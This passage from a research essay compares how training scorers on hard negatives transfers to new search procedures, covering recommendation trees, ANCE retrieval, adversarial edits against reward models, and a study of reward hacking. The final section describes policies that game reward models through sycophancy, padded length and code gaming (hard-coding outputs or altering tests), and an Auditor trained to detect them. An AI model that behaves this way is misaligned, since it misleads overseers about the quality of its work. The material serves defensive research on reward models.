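Their other change, which is more relevant to mining, was to train the scorer on the branches that the current beam search visits, instead of the relevant branches plus a random sample. The table shows recall, the share of a user's later items that appear among 200 recommendations.

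| Training | Amazon Books | UserBehavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both changes | 16.4% | 15.7% |
| Without the new labels | 16.2% | 15.6% |
| Without the branches visited by beam search | 13.7% | 15.3% |
| Best earlier tree method | 12.6% | 14.8% |

On Amazon Books, training on the visited branches accounts for 2.7 points of recall and the new labels for only 0.2. This supports the DAgger argument for mining with the search that will run in deployment, but the effect was much smaller on the other data set. The comparison was also with a random sample rather than hard negatives from another search, so it doesn't show how well negatives mined with one search would work for another.

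Scoring is also easier in a recommendation tree because the same branches appear in training and testing. If the scorer overrates a particular branch, training can correct that branch's score directly. Long reasoning prefixes rarely repeat word for word, so a PRM has to generalise from the prefixes in its training data.

### One retriever's negatives and another's candidates

Document retrieval is closer to hard-negative mining in the sense used for PRMs. A dense retriever turns the query and each document into lists of numbers and scores how similar they are. Training it requires irrelevant documents, which developers often take from the results of BM25, an older method that matches words.

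In *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020) instead let the retriever search the whole collection during training and took negatives from its top 200 results. They refreshed the search index every 10,000 training batches. Their method, ANCE, is based on the observation that a negative the model already scores low produces almost no gradient, so the model learns almost nothing from it. Nearly all random negatives already score low.

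Each model was tested both on reordering the top 100 candidates from BM25 and on searching the whole collection itself, which gives a crossed table. The measure is NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant texts appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Source of negatives | Passages, BM25's candidates | Passages, own search | Documents, BM25's candidates | Documents, own search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
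| Random | 0.605 | 0.552 | 0.615 | 0.543 |
| BM25 | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.626 | 0.529 |
| Own search, refreshed (ANCE) | 0.677 | 0.648 | 0.641 | 0.615 |

On BM25's candidates, training with BM25 negatives worked better than training with random ones for both passages and documents. When the model did its own search, BM25 negatives still helped with passages but did slightly worse than random negatives with documents. Switching to ANCE added 0.013 and 0.015 on BM25's candidates, compared with 0.057 and 0.086 under the model's own search. A developer who tested only on BM25's candidates would have seen little reason to mine new negatives.

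I find this experiment the most suggestive of these for step scorers. Negatives from a fixed, weaker search prepared the model well for that search's candidates but less well for candidates from the model's own search. Negatives from the model's own search helped in both settings.

The ANCE models were first trained on BM25 negatives, so the last row reflects both sources. Extra training alone doesn't explain the gain, because models that had the same start and then continued with a mixture of BM25 and random negatives scored 0.591 on passages and 0.540 on documents under their own search. But ANCE both mined its own negatives and refreshed them during training, so the table can't show whether one batch of self-mined negatives would have been enough.

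Refreshing the negatives takes a lot of compute even here. Xiong and colleagues used as many processors to re-encode the collection as to train the model. Labeling takes no extra work, because ANCE treats every retrieved text that nobody marked as relevant as a negative, though some of those texts may be relevant. The equivalent shortcut for a PRM would be to treat every solution that differs from the reference as wrong, which would mislabel far too many correct solutions.

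### One edit in training, hundreds in the test

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compares more combinations of training and test conditions, across three kinds of scorer: dense retrievers, rerankers that reorder search results, and reward models that score a chatbot's responses.

Their attacks are of two kinds. Edit attacks make many small changes to a bad text until it outscores a good one. These can be simple changes to characters and words, or replacements found using the scorer's gradients or a separate language model. Insertion attacks add unrelated text, such as a random sentence. Against a reward model, an insertion attack counts as successful if it raises the score of a good response.

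For most of the training methods, Tamber and colleagues altered each training text once and penalised the scorer if the altered version scored higher than the original. The edit attacks in the test were far stronger. They used a beam search that kept 16 versions of a text, tried 16 changes to each, and ran for up to 512 steps. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against the reward model, with the average number of edits in brackets, counting each failed attack as 512 edits.

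| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided edits | Model-guided edits | Inserted sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided edits | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Shifts in the word embeddings | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
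| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Training on single edits partly protected the scorers against a long search. An attacker using simple edits needed about 2.6 times as many and still succeeded two times out of three. This gives some support to the idea that negatives from a weak search can help against a stronger one, provided both exploit the same kind of weakness. Tamber and colleagues warn that a smaller attack budget would have made the scorers look more robust than they were. A transfer test with a narrow beam could overstate robustness in the same way.

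Protection carried over much less reliably between the two families. Training the reward model on inserted sentences also made edit attacks harder, but the reranker showed no sign of transfer in either direction. Training it on inserted sentences slightly raised the success rate of simple edits, from 94.2% to 96.2%, and training it on simple edits slightly raised the success rate of inserted sentences, from 21.1% to 23.0%. Training on paraphrases did little against any attack.

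The combined method applied one randomly chosen alteration to each text and shifted the embeddings throughout. It protected the reward model best or nearly best in every column, but the reranker resisted gradient-guided edits better when trained on those edits alone (88.3% against 94.5%). Accuracy on ordinary comparisons barely changed. A developer who doesn't know which search will run in deployment might reasonably mine negatives with several, although this experiment mixed kinds of alteration rather than search procedures.

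The combined reward model also helped in a setting without edits. A judge model preferred responses from an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the combined model in 46.3% of comparisons and responses from a policy trained with the ordinary scorer in 42.6%. With a stronger penalty on drifting from the original policy, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Both differences were statistically significant, and the policies trained with the combined model drifted less.

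All of this depends on labels staying correct after the text is altered. An irrelevant passage is still irrelevant after a few words change, so the researchers never had to check it again. But a small change can make a wrong step correct. For example, replacing the 7 in 5x = 6x − 7 with 14 makes the line correct, so a scorer should then give it a higher score.

### Exploits and protection across domains

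*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies three kinds of exploit in reward models: sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), excessive length, and code gaming (passing visible tests by hard-coding the outputs or altering the tests).

The method trains two models against a fixed scorer. A "Hacker" learns to write responses that receive high rewards, and an "Auditor" learns to recognise exploits from the scorer's internal activations. The Hacker also receives more reward when the Auditor classifies its responses as genuine. A new policy then trains on the original reward multiplied by a power of the Auditor's confidence that the response is genuine, so suspected exploits receive little reward.

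In a baseline close to mining, Beigi and colleagues retrained the scorer on the Hacker's responses and then trained a new policy against the retrained scorer. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Measure | Before reward training | Original scorer | Retrained scorer | Original scorer with Auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Response length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
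| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Retraining removed 73% of the rise in sycophancy and 79% of the rise in length, but only 46% of the rise in code gaming. It also lowered the policy's helpfulness score to 70.4, compared with 79.2 under the original scorer and 78.6 with the Auditor. Negatives from one policy therefore protected the scorer fairly well against another, but both policies started from the same fine-tuned model and were trained with the same algorithm, so the experiment didn't test a stronger or unfamiliar policy.

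Beigi and colleagues attribute the Auditor's advantage to continuous monitoring, whereas a retrained scorer is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. That explanation is doubtful because the Auditor is also frozen while the new policy trains. The Auditor's access to the scorer's internal activations seems at least as likely to explain the advantage.

Training transferred unevenly between domains. An Auditor trained on sycophancy cut average response length from 347 to 178 tokens, close to the 165 reached by an Auditor trained on all three domains. An Auditor trained on length cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, compared with 39.2% for the one trained on all three. But the sycophancy Auditor reduced code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while training on all three domains reduced it to 21.4%.

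Detection followed the same pattern. The Auditor's AUC was 0.75 to 0.77 when it was trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, but only 0.55 to 0.62 (chance is 0.5) when either the training or the test domain was code gaming. Code-gaming responses form a separate cluster in the scorer's internal representations. This fits Joo and Klabjan's assumption that a scorer makes similar errors on texts it represents similarly, though three domains are too few to establish a rule.

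The exploits spread more easily than the protection. Training the Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it only on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. A policy could similarly carry a habit from one kind of problem to another for which the scorer was not trained on relevant negatives. A transfer test for a PRM should therefore include problem types that supplied none of the mined steps. Finding such a habit in mathematics would be harder than counting tokens or inspecting altered tests, because someone would have to check the reasoning in each new kind of solution.
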